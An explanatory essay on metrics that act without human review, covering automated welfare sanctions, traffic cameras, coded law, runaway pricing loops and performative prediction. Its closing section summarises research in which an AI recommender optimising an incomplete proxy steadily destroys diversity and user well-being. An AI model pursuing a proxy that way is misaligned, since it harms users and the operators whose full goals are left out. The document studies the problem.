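# Metrics that act without human judgement: automated pricing, allocation and sanctions

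## What is the difference between a metric that informs and a metric that acts?

A metric is a number that an organisation records and uses to judge a person, a case or a situation, such as a credit score, a count of late deliveries or the reading on a radar gun. Welfare offices, banks, employers and police forces have long relied on metrics, and usually someone read the number before anyone acted on it. In some settings, software now uses the number to set the price, divide the money or impose the penalty itself.

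Suppose a jobseeker must attend appointments with an adviser to keep her unemployment benefit, and she misses one. In one office, the absence appears on an official's screen. The official calls her, learns that her son was in hospital, and books another date. In another office, the same entry goes to the payment software, which stops her money the next day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes an Australian scheme similar to the second arrangement. It runs on a mostly automated computer system, in which missed obligations can earn demerit points and repeated demerits can lead to the loss of the payment.

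The attendance record is a *proxy*, a metric that an organisation uses in place of something that matters but is harder to measure. The office wants to know whether the jobseeker is looking for work, but it counts attendance instead. *Proxy drift* is the growing gap between a proxy and what it stands for. People may game the proxy by signing in and doing nothing else. Conditions may change. If the office moves its appointments to the telephone, for example, a jobseeker may miss one because of a flat battery. Or the proxy may have been flawed from the start, and the flaw spreads as the organisation uses the number for more purposes.

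Stopping the payment is *actuation*, the step that changes something in the world. The first office has a *dashboard*, a display of metrics that a person reads before deciding what to do. An *interpretive step* comes between the dashboard and the actuation, when a person decides what the metric means in the case at hand. *Interpretive slack* is the official's freedom at that step to discount, question or ignore the number, or to delay acting on it. The second office has no such step. It may well have a *closed loop*, in which a metric triggers an action and the action's effects feed into the next reading of the metric. If the jobseeker loses her benefit, cannot pay her phone bill and so misses the call about her next appointment, the penalty has helped to produce the evidence for another penalty.

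An official who reads the number can respond to a bad one in two ways. *Case correction* means putting right one decision that the metric got wrong, such as by excusing the woman whose son was in hospital. *Metric revision* means getting the rule changed, for example after noticing that a third of all absences come from one cancelled bus route. If an office is good at excusing people but bad at changing rules, jobseekers are still better off than they would be with the software, but the proxy keeps drifting from what it is meant to measure.

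### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about drift comes from central banking. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, intending it as a joke, that an observed regularity in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually say, more loosely, that a measure used for control tends to stop measuring well. *Goodhart's Law* (2018), a repost of his own recollections, explains that the relationships underlying monetary targets had weakened, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the targets the authorities had chosen.

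Goodhart's law describes a tendency without specifying its mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, the simplest of which requires no cheating. Suppose the metric M equals the true goal G plus random noise, and an authority acts on everyone whose M passes a threshold. People with a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have a lot of noise. For example, G might be a jobseeker's reluctance to look for work, and the noise might come from late buses and sick children. If both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, people with an M of 2 have an average G of 1, and people with an M of 4 have an average G of 2. The gap between M and G therefore widens, on average, as the authority acts on more extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism regressional and hold that no choice of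 an inexact metric avoids it.

Their other mechanisms require further conditions. Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Causal failure occurs when the authority's own intervention changes that relation, as with the jobseeker's unpaid phone bill. Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims, who manipulates the metric once the authority has started to use it.

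Regressional error arises whether a clerk or a program applies the threshold. But a clerk who phones to ask what explains a result is in effect taking a second measurement, of the noise in the first.

### Five steps from display to irreversible action

Some arrangements fall between the office where somebody phones and the office where the money stops automatically. A five-step scale covers most of them. It also uses the term *override* for a person's decision to depart from what the system recommends or would do by default.

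| Step | After the missed appointment | What it takes for the jobseeker to be paid |
|---|---|---|
| The metric is on display | An official sees the absence and decides what to do, if anything | Nothing: payment continues by default |
| The system recommends | The screen proposes a suspension | An official rejects the proposal |
| The system acts unless overridden | The payment will stop on Friday | An official notices in time and overrides |
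| The system acts and the person may appeal | The payment stops | The jobseeker learns how to object, objects and wins |
| The system acts and nothing can reverse it | The payment stops for good | Nothing will do it |

The right-hand column matters more than the middle one. The effort needed to prevent a mistake grows down the column, and at the appeal step it shifts from a salaried official to the person who has just lost her income. Even a successful appeal may not restore everything she lost, because back payments replace the missing benefit but do not undo an eviction in the meantime.

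Prices fit the scale a little awkwardly. If a hotel's software resets room rates every hour according to bookings, and a manager can block a rate before guests see it, the software acts unless overridden. Without the manager, there is no obvious appeal step, because a guest who dislikes the rate is expected to go elsewhere. For prices, the customer's ability to refuse takes the place of the appeal available for benefits and fines, but it is a poor substitute when the customer has nowhere else to go.

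The scale covers only part of a longer process, which Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) divide into surveillance, analysis and action in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. Surveillance detects a possible offence. Analysis identifies the suspect, decides guilt or innocence and sets the sentence. Action carries out the sentence, for example by posting a ticket or jailing somebody. The paper's worked example is the red-light camera. A sensor is triggered when a car enters the junction on red, though many cameras allow a grace period of one or two tenths of a second. Software then looks up the number plate and finds the registered owner's address, and a machine prints and mails the ticket. In the terms used above, surveillance produces the metric, analysis includes the interpretive step, and action is actuation.

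Each stage can be automated to a different degree. Hartzog and colleagues suggest grading automation from none to full, as engineers do for self-driving cars. The grade depends on whether people gather the data, analyse it or review the decision, and on whether the process runs at human or machine speed. A police officer with a speed gun has automated only the measurement. But automating one stage can create a reason to automate the next. Cheap surveillance can flag far more cases than staff can read, which is a reason to automate the analysis, and automated analysis can find more violations than staff can punish. Hartzog and colleagues recommend deliberately preserving some inefficiency.

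### Where the caseworkers' discretion went

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows two Dutch agencies, one that hands out money and one that issues fines, along most of this scale. It starts with the street-level bureaucrat, political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals with citizens directly and has real discretion over what they get.

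The officials who awarded student grants had wide discretion. They knew many of the students, sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They might also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

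The agency introduced computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s the system had reached the recommendation step, and officials could do little more than accept or reject what it proposed. After a new Student Finance Act took effect in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. The agency had moved from recommendation to action with appeal, apparently skipping the step where an official could intervene before the system acted.

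Speeding fines went through the same change in a single step. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let the driver off with a warning. If the driver got a ticket and did not pay, a prosecutor could reduce the amount or drop the case, and a judge had the final say. Under the new system, a camera photographs the plate, police clerks enter the data, and a central collection agency turns the files into fixed fines without anyone assessing them. An official looks at the circumstances only if the driver appeals to the prosecutor.

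Yet the scope of the appeal had narrowed. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine for a driver who showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, the law no longer permitted that. Because what an appeal body can consider matters as much as whether one exists, the same fine can be at the appeal step for a driver who disputes the reading and at the irreversible step for one who says the sign was missing.

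Bovens and Zouridis call the intermediate arrangement, in which an official works at a screen, a screen-level bureaucracy, and the final one, in which no official handles the individual case, a system-level bureaucracy. Part of their explanation is that automating one step of a process forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it. A template that fixes the layout of decisions requires the agency to define categories of decision. Those categories determine which facts it needs, so it can then standardise the form that collects them. Hartzog and colleagues describe pressure running forwards from detection to punishment, but in the Dutch grants office it also ran backwards, from the printed letter to the questions on the application.

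Discretion moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who chose the definitions and turned vague statutory terms into decision trees. Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. For example, somebody used this discretion to set the red-light camera's grace period, a fraction of a second that applies to every driver. The designers of the student finance system also used it when they interpreted the rules on travel expenses, but the administrative court rejected their interpretation.

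The old offices had faults too. An official who saw a student's car in the car park could hold it against the student, which software that cannot see the car park cannot do. Bovens and Zouridis also cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully, and that most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too much. On that evidence, the official at the screen may be the worst of the three arrangements. But legal quality measures only whether a decision follows the rule, so the finding doesn't show whether the rule still does what the legislature wanted.

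Bovens and Zouridis also limit their Dutch history to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases. They expect automation to be easiest where the law has an if/then form, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. In a later chapter, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) apply the system-level label to organisations that use data science to optimise their resources and intervention strategies.

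### The claim in three parts

An organisation that takes its officials out of the process may lose its protection against drift. That conclusion contains three claims, and each needs separate evidence.

1. Human interpretation checked drift. For this to be true, people at the interpretive step must have noticed when a metric was going wrong, and their noticing must have changed something. Officials who accepted whatever the computer proposed checked nothing. Officials who quietly excused deserving cases protected those people, and may have hidden the fault from anyone able to mend it.

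2. Human interpretation was the main check. Courts, auditors, journalists, legislators and dissatisfied customers can also force an organisation to change a metric. It was a court that rejected the travel-expense rule. If such outside bodies did most of the correcting all along, removing the caseworker costs less than it appears to, unless they depended on caseworkers to learn that anything was wrong.

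3. Automation removes the check rather than moving it. The Dutch cases are awkward for this claim, since designers gained much of the discretion that caseworkers lost. But a designer exercises it in advance, for everybody at once, and does not hear about the son in hospital unless somebody passes the news on. The claim stands or falls on whether people in that position find out that a proxy has drifted, and whether they can change it when they do.

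## What did people do between the number and the action?

People who decided how to act on a metric did at least five things. They made exceptions, discounted numbers they knew were unreliable, slowed action down, refused to act, and told somebody that the metric was failing. These kinds of judgement protect against different faults, and an official can be good at one and useless at another.

Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, approved every ticket from the city's red-light cameras, according to an interview cited by Hartzog and colleagues. Most mornings he reviewed the cases the camera company had waiting for him, usually about 40 cars. He checked whether each car had crossed the line, whether the light was red, whether the photograph was clear and whether the driver's face matched the licensing records. This took a few hours, and he rejected about 20% of the cases.

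Some of those he turned down were *exceptions*. If a car was over the line but "just real close", he let it go. The metric was correct, but he still thought the driver shouldn't get a ticket. The law sometimes allows exceptions too, since many offences have a necessity defence for people who broke a rule to prevent a greater harm, such as by speeding to get someone to hospital. Police officers also make exceptions without relying on a formal defence. According to *Situational and Attitudinal Explanations of Police Behavior*, officers seldom invoke the law in their daily work and commonly act informally.

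In other cases Silva *discounted* the evidence. He doubted the reading itself, whatever he thought of the driver, because a large vehicle hid the line or the picture was too poor. Discounting often depends on knowing something the sensor misses. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records a proper stop because its wheels had stopped turning. Someone who knew it had snowed that morning could tell that the record was wrong.

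He also *slowed the rate* of action because he was one man clicking through a website. Using people has this effect whether or not anyone intends it, and it limits how much damage a bad metric can do in a week. But it delays good decisions as well as bad ones, so it harms people waiting for a benefit even as it protects people facing a penalty. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky argued that officials with too many clients and too little time ration their services, often by making people wait, and that the routines they invent to cope effectively become the policy the public experiences.

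*Refusal* is rarer and more public. In January 2013, teachers at Garfield High School in Seattle announced that they would not give their students the MAP, a district-wide computerised test. They also *reported* what they thought was wrong with it. Among other complaints, they said that the test did not match what they taught and that, for high-school students, its margin of error was larger than the expected gain in scores. The teachers had a stake in the matter, since the district also used the scores to judge them. That May, the district made the test optional for its high schools. The Seattle teachers both refused and reported, but an official who declines to sign a penalty without giving a reason may only send the file to another official.

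### Correcting the case and revising the metric

Exceptions and discounts are forms of case correction. Metric revision requires somebody to notice that several bad cases share a cause and persuade a person with authority over the metric to change it. The Seattle teachers did this. Nothing in Silva's account suggests that his rejections led anyone to move a camera or change its settings, although a camera that trucks keep blocking is an obvious candidate.

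Correcting individual cases can even get in the way of revising the metric. In the office where a third of missed appointments come from one cancelled bus route, nobody loses money or complains if every adviser believes the excuse and books another date. The manager sees few penalties and no appeals, and concludes that attendance is a good measure of effort. The kinder and more competent the advisers are, the better the metric looks. The advisers hide the metric's flaw without any bad faith, though officials can also use the same freedom to hide their own failures.

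An adviser also has reasons to keep quiet. Writing up the problem takes time and may reveal that she has been bending the rule. She may not even think the rule is at fault. Maynard-Moody and Musheno's *State Agent or Citizen Agent* (2000) draws on stories told by police officers, teachers and vocational counsellors to contrast two accounts of discretion. In the "state agent" account, common in the scholarly literature, workers apply, adapt or evade rules, often to make their own jobs easier or safer. In the "citizen agent" account, which the workers themselves tended to give, they respond to the person in front of them and judge what that person deserves, sometimes to their own detriment. A worker who sees her job this second way may go to great trouble for a client she thinks worthy. But because she explains the exception by the client's merits, she learns little about the metric and has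 nothing to report.

*When logic lays down the law* (2018) considers the opposite extreme, in which the algorithm is itself the law. A person can't argue that an official misapplied the rule in their case, because the program's output defines what the rule means. They can only object to the law as a whole. Someone who wants last month's payment would therefore have to get the metric revised, which is much harder than getting a single decision corrected.

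Correction and revision can move in different directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a week by hand and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong. Officials notice and fix 30% of those errors, or six, which leaves 14 standing. They report 5% of the fixes upwards, so a manager receives about one report every three weeks. The organisation then automates and, because each decision now costs little, makes 20,000 a week. At the same error rate, 400 are wrong. Appeals reverse 1% of these errors, so four reversals a week reach head office and 396 errors stand.

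The last row of the table also assumes that a manager suspects a pattern only after ten such signals. The middle column shows how the manual office would do if officials reported every error they fixed.

| Invented figures, per week | By hand | By hand, all fixes reported | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Errors put right | 6 | 6 | 4 |
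| Errors left standing | 14 | 14 | 396 |
| Signals reaching a manager | 0.3 | 6 | 4 |
| Errors left standing by the tenth signal | about 470 | about 23 | 990 |

The automated office gets its tenth signal in two and a half weeks, while the manual office takes 33 weeks. Evidence of errors therefore builds up much faster in the automated office, but that office still harms about twice as many people before anyone suspects a problem. Even then, someone has to read the appeals as evidence about the metric. If the appeals staff close each case after a reversal and look no further, the four weekly signals go unused and 396 errors stand every week indefinitely.

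Most of the extra harm comes from the volume of decisions. At 1,000 decisions a week, the automated office would leave 19.8 errors standing each week, compared with 14 in the manual office, which is worse but not dramatically so. The manual office's weakness is that its officials fix errors without reporting them. If they reported every fix, the office would reach ten signals in under two weeks, with about 23 errors left standing.

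Different percentages could reverse the result of the comparison. The calculation also assumes that officials are right when they override the metric, which is an empirical question, and that the errors share a cause that ten signals could reveal. Appeals are also a skewed sample, because they come from people who know how to appeal and have grounds the appeal body will consider. Dutch drivers could no longer win an appeal on the ground that a traffic sign was missing, so such cases would have produced no reversals, however many there were.

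### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

The designers who took over the Dutch caseworkers' discretion had to interpret vague statutory terms. A 2013 experiment, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, tested how much a rule as plain as a speed limit leaves to interpretation. Lisa Shay, a computer scientist at the US Military Academy at West Point, ran it with Hartzog, Conti and John Nelson, her co-authors on the later work about inefficient enforcement.

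In an experiment by four academics, 52 programmers each worked alone to write a program that would count speeding violations and issue mock tickets. The data were an hour of speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and the speed limits along the route. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another had to implement its intent, and a third received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had both checked.

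All 52 programs processed the same drive. The number of tickets they issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*. Hartzog and colleagues later put the upper figure at more than 500 tickets for a one-hour trip, on a route where at most two police cars waited on any given day.

Much of the difference arose because the speed limit doesn't define what counts as one offence. This hardly matters when a police officer takes a single reading with a speed gun. But a sensor that samples continuously may record several hundred readings above the limit during one long descent, and a programmer must decide whether to count one violation or several hundred. The programmer must also decide how much excess to tolerate. The car in the experiment sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set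 exactly to the limit, so a program with no tolerance penalised the driver for speeding caused by the terrain.

The experiment has obvious weaknesses as a guide to real systems. The programmers were students with no legal training, and no police force would deploy their first drafts. The design also created part of the spread, since the experimenters told one group to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent. Still, an agency that orders software to "enforce the speed limit" has to choose between those two instructions, and may not realise it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the presenters warned against outsourcing such coding to third parties, because someone with real authority to make rules should decide even details that look minor. When the experimenters asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs,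 all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding legal expertise helps programmers put law into code accurately. They asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell members of the public how the law applied to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong legal advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, and participants did not recognise the errors in their own tools. These were again small teams of students working under time pressure, though Escher and colleagues point out that real legal software is often built on short timelines by developers without training in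 both fields.

The harshness is the more worrying part. If coding errors were evenly balanced, some people would get more than they should and others less. Errors that lean towards strictness mostly harm the people subject to the rule. An automated system applies those errors to all of them, whereas a tired clerk who misreads the statute one afternoon wrongs only that afternoon's applicants.

Careful coding of legal rules does much better. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a finding that legally trained people who coded the Australian Copyright Act diverged unless they first agreed on its key terms, which suggests that much of the divergence is avoidable. It also describes Mlang, a system for running the French income tax rules as code, which passed all 476 usable test cases for 2018 written by the tax administration's lawyers. The lawyers had worked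 out the right answers separately, so the programmers could find their own mistakes. Neither the West Point students nor the bankruptcy teams had a comparable set of answers to check against.

A good team can do some of the official's interpreting while it writes the code. It can discount a sensor that fails in snow, build in a margin for hills, and write exceptions for circumstances it foresees.

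### The case for keeping some inefficiency

Drawing on the 500 tickets, Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote most existing laws when detecting, prosecuting and punishing an offence took a lot of labour. Legislators could therefore assume that the police would catch only some offenders and forgive some of those. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren describes a Maryland motorway with a posted limit of 55 miles an hour, where anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind. He suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be "optimal hypocrisy", because the strict text satisfies activists while everyone else lives under the lax practice.

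If a legislature sets a fine expecting police to miss most offenders, automating enforcement can raise the average penalty without anyone amending the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a legislature wants each speeding trip to cost the driver $2 on average and expects police to catch one trip in a hundred. It sets the fine at $200. If cameras then catch every trip, the average cost rises to $200, a hundred times what the legislature intended.

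Hartzog and colleagues therefore propose a conservation rule, under which an agency that makes one stage of enforcement more efficient should preserve or add a roughly proportional amount of inefficiency at another. The agency should have people review what the sensors flag if it automates surveillance, review the decision if it automates the analysis, and hear appeals if it automates the punishment. The inefficiency can also come from a legal limit on a technology, as when police need authorisation to tap a telephone, or from citizens' freedom to take countermeasures such as wearing masks. Iowa City adopted an extreme version in an ordinance that barred automated devices from enforcing traffic rules unless an officer was at the scene, saw the offence and issued the ticket in person.

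That rule depends on review being "proportional", but it gives no unit for measuring this. Nobody can say how many hours of review balance one camera, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that the theory needs refinement for each setting. The legislature could instead rewrite the law, either by cutting the fine to $2 or by raising the limit to the speed that people really drive. That would revise the metric openly, which seems more honest than relying on slow paperwork to soften a rule that nobody wants enforced.

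They answer that a rewritten rule still has to settle everything in advance, and that potholes, fallen trees and medical emergencies will keep occurring. They also argue, citing Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, that people sometimes need to be able to break a law to show that it is unjust. The first argument is convincing for exceptions. The second is less convincing for speeding, and civil disobedients have often wanted to be arrested.

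A more damaging objection is that leniency has never been equally shared. Hartzog and colleagues themselves quote the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argues that police discretion makes stereotyping especially dangerous and alienates whole communities when officers repeatedly single out their members. Officers often use a traffic stop as a pretext to look for evidence of another crime, and replacing stops with cameras would remove that pretext. Drivers may also get leniency for odd reasons. *The value of remorse* (2011), a survey of drivers in the United States and Canada whom the police had stopped for speeding, found that those who reported apologising received lower fines. The result is only suggestive, because the drivers described their own behaviour. But an apology has no bearing on how dangerous the driving was, and some people find it much easier than others to talk to a police officer.

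The objection applies more strongly to some kinds of inefficiency than to others. A margin of five miles an hour in the software applies equally to every driver, and so does a weekly limit on tickets if the city picks the cases at random. Slowing and discounting don't require anyone to decide who deserves mercy, and an agency can keep both without showing the reviewer the driver's face or name. Exceptions are harder, because an official can't excuse a driver on the way to hospital without learning about the driver, and what she learns may include race, accent and manner. Iowa City's ordinance keeps the officer at the roadside, so the whole problem remains. Hartzog and colleagues concede that removing discretion has advantages in some areas. Their conservation rule would be stronger if they specified which kinds of inefficiency to keep.

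Unequal leniency also weakens the pressure to revise a metric. If officials quietly excuse articulate and well-connected people, those best able to get a bad rule changed are never affected by it. Uniform enforcement annoys a wider range of people. In Arlington, Texas, opponents of red-light cameras collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a vote, and 59% of voters supported a ban. The vote did bring a revision, though the ballot offered a ban on the cameras rather than a longer grace period.

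## How does a loop behave when nobody interprets the metric?

When no person reviews a metric before the system acts on it, the loop's behaviour depends largely on its *loop gain*, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies an error. An $8 error shrinks to $4, then $2, and soon becomes negligible if the gain is 0.5, but grows to $16, then $32, if the gain is 2. If the gain is negative, the error also switches direction on every trip, so a price that was too high becomes too low.

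### Two booksellers and a fly

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Sellers were offering 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he followed the prices of the two new copies and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

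Multiplying the two figures gives a loop gain of about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27% a day. Under these rules, a book that starts at $100 passes $23 million in 52 rounds. The actual price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

Each rule makes commercial sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen's preferred explanation for bordeebook is that it didn't own the book and meant to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered, so it needed a margin. The fault came from the two rules interacting, so nobody could have found it by inspecting only one seller's program.

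On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed, and The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) credited profnath. The new bordeebook price was 1.270589 times profnath's, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. If profnath had corrected this case without revising the metric, by resetting its price and then switching its old rule back on, both prices would have passed $23 million again in under eight weeks.

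The person who stopped the loop needed no special skill, since the same website listed used copies at $35.54. Eisen remarked that the programs had no "sanity check", and a line of code capping the price at $500 would also have worked, if the programmer had thought of it. A lower gain wouldn't have been enough to produce a sensible price. If bordeebook had matched profnath's price, the gain would have been 0.9983, and both prices would have sunk slowly towards zero. Neither rule was based on what the book cost or what a reader would pay for it.

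### A loop can settle in a bad place

Many systems predict something about people, act on the prediction and then learn from the results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

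Let θ stand for the model's settings. When the bank lends according to θ, it sees a particular mix of applicants and outcomes, which Perdomo and colleagues write as D(θ). A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. To retrain the model, the bank picks the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous settings produced. Whether repeated retraining settles down depends on three quantities:

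- ε is the population's sensitivity to the model. If the settings change by some distance, the data shift by at most ε times that distance. (The shift in the data is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of data into the other.)
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. It sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards, which guarantees a bowl with a single definite bottom.

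Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single set of settings if ε is less than γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to those settings by at most εβ/γ, which is therefore an upper bound on the loop gain and is below 1 under this condition. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining fails to settle in some cases.

In an invented example, a bank predicts one default rate for a group of borrowers and sets their interest accordingly. At the lowest interest rate, 4% would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest enough to add half a point to the actual rate, so ε is 0.5. With squared error, β and γ both equal 2, and the loop settles if ε is below 1. The bank predicts 4% and sees 6% default. It retrains, predicts 6% and sees 7%, then predicts 7% and sees 7.5%. The predictions approach 8%, and the remaining gap halves each time. If each point of predicted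 risk added 1.1 points instead, the predictions would climb from 4% to 8.4% to 13.2% and onward until nearly everybody defaulted.

At 8% the model is perfectly calibrated, because the bank predicts that 8% of borrowers will default and 8% do. An audit of its accuracy would find nothing wrong, yet half the defaults happen only because the bank expected them. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, as distinct from a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data that result from its own use. In this invented case, the bank would make smaller errors by predicting that nobody will default and charging everyone the lowest rate. Its average squared error would fall from 0.074 to 0.040, because fewer people would default. Retraining would move the bank away from that policy, because 4% of borrowers would still default and the next model would raise its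 prediction.

How much worse a stable model can be than the optimal one depends on the sensitivity, ε. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two lie close together when ε is small and the loss does not change too quickly with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest possible loss on the data it produces. This happens when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β itself, a range in which retraining is guaranteed to settle on that model. Both comparisons use the bank's own loss function. If that function leaves out a default's effect on the borrower, even the optimal model does not account for it.

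The convergence result has fairly demanding assumptions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the three conditions on sensitivity, smoothness and convexity fails, and the loss functions of large neural networks are generally not convex. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same population. This assumption fails if, for example, a borrower has already lost her house, because she doesn't return to her old circumstances when the bank goes back to its old model.

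A loan officer can ask a defaulter what went wrong and hear that it was the interest payments, which more retraining can't reveal. Software could test for this by charging some borrowers a lower rate and comparing the results, but someone would first have to suspect that the rate was the cause.

### How acting on a signal can empty it

Some metrics come from people who anticipate how an institution will respond to those metrics. Suppose a central bank wants 2% inflation and reacts only to private forecasts. The forecasters see a problem that will push inflation to 5% unless the bank raises interest rates. If they forecast 5%, the bank raises rates, inflation comes in at 2%, and the forecast is wrong. If they forecast 2%, the bank does nothing, inflation reaches 5%, and the forecast is wrong again.

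Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied the problem in a fuller model with sluggish prices and economic shocks. They found that strictly targeting private forecasts is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's forecasts are right given how everyone, including the bank, will behave. Policies close to strict targeting are also likely to work badly. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy.

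Share prices raise the same difficulty. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) discusses a board that looks at its company's share price when deciding whether to replace the chief executive. Suppose, with invented figures, that company A's shares are worth $40 under its present chief executive and $60 under a new one. Company B's shares are worth $60 under its present chief executive, who should stay. If traders expect both boards to decide correctly, both shares trade at $60, and the price no longer shows which company needs a new chief executive.

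Now suppose the board hands the decision to a program that replaces the chief executive whenever the share price falls below $50. For company A, no price is consistent with this rule. At $40, the program would replace the chief executive, which would make the shares worth $60. At $60, it would keep the chief executive, and the shares would be worth only $40. If a replacement always adds $20 to the value of a share, the same is true of every company whose shares are worth at least $30 but less than $50 under the present chief executive.

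The board can avoid this problem if it knows something that isn't in the price. Suppose it has its own estimate of what the shares are worth under the present chief executive, and this estimate is never off by more than $9. When the price is $60, company A's board will get an estimate between $31 and $49, and company B's will get one between $51 and $69. The two ranges don't overlap, so each board can tell what its price means. If the estimates could be off by $15, an estimate of $50 would fit either company.

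In their general model, Bond and colleagues find that a decision-maker with fairly precise information of his own can learn from the price and intervene correctly. One with moderately precise information may intervene too much or too little, and one with poor information cannot learn enough from the price to follow the policy he prefers. They assume the market knows the company's condition perfectly, but the board's cruder estimate is still useful because it helps the board tell which of the price's two possible meanings is correct.

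The confusion arises because the intervention raises the value of the shares. If a bank regulator would instead respond with a fire sale that hurts shareholders, a weak bank's low share price would fall further, and the regulator could still tell weak banks from sound ones. When intervention helps shareholders, Bond and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker could improve the signal by following several of the company's securities, publishing his own information, or creating a security that pays out if he intervenes.

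A mechanical response can also discourage people from supplying information. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, argue that a government that learns from prices may give speculators less reason to trade on what they know. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) explains the mechanism. Speculators dislike risk, so they trade more when the government removes some of their uncertainty by acting partly on information from outside the market. When it relies more heavily on the price, they lose that benefit and trade less, so the price reflects less of what they know.

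These results apply to metrics that reflect people's expectations of the action, such as prices, forecasts and perhaps credit ratings. An attendance record is different, because an absence stays on it even when people expect a caseworker to help.

### When the target leaves something out

The booksellers' rules left out the value of the book, and the bank's loss function may leave out the borrower. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when a system keeps improving a proxy that omits some of what its owner cares about.

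Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. The table uses this value function and resource limit, with invented starting figures.

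| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works well at first, which is presumably why the designers chose it. From the midway point on, every further gain in the proxy reduces the overall value, though someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout. Gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy score eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being.

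The general theorem covers any number of attributes and any proxy that omits at least one of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of each attribute is better, that more of each uses up resources, and that the system keeps going until the proxy reaches its maximum. They also assume that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level of value, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall a long way before it reaches its minimum. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the overall value below any chosen level.

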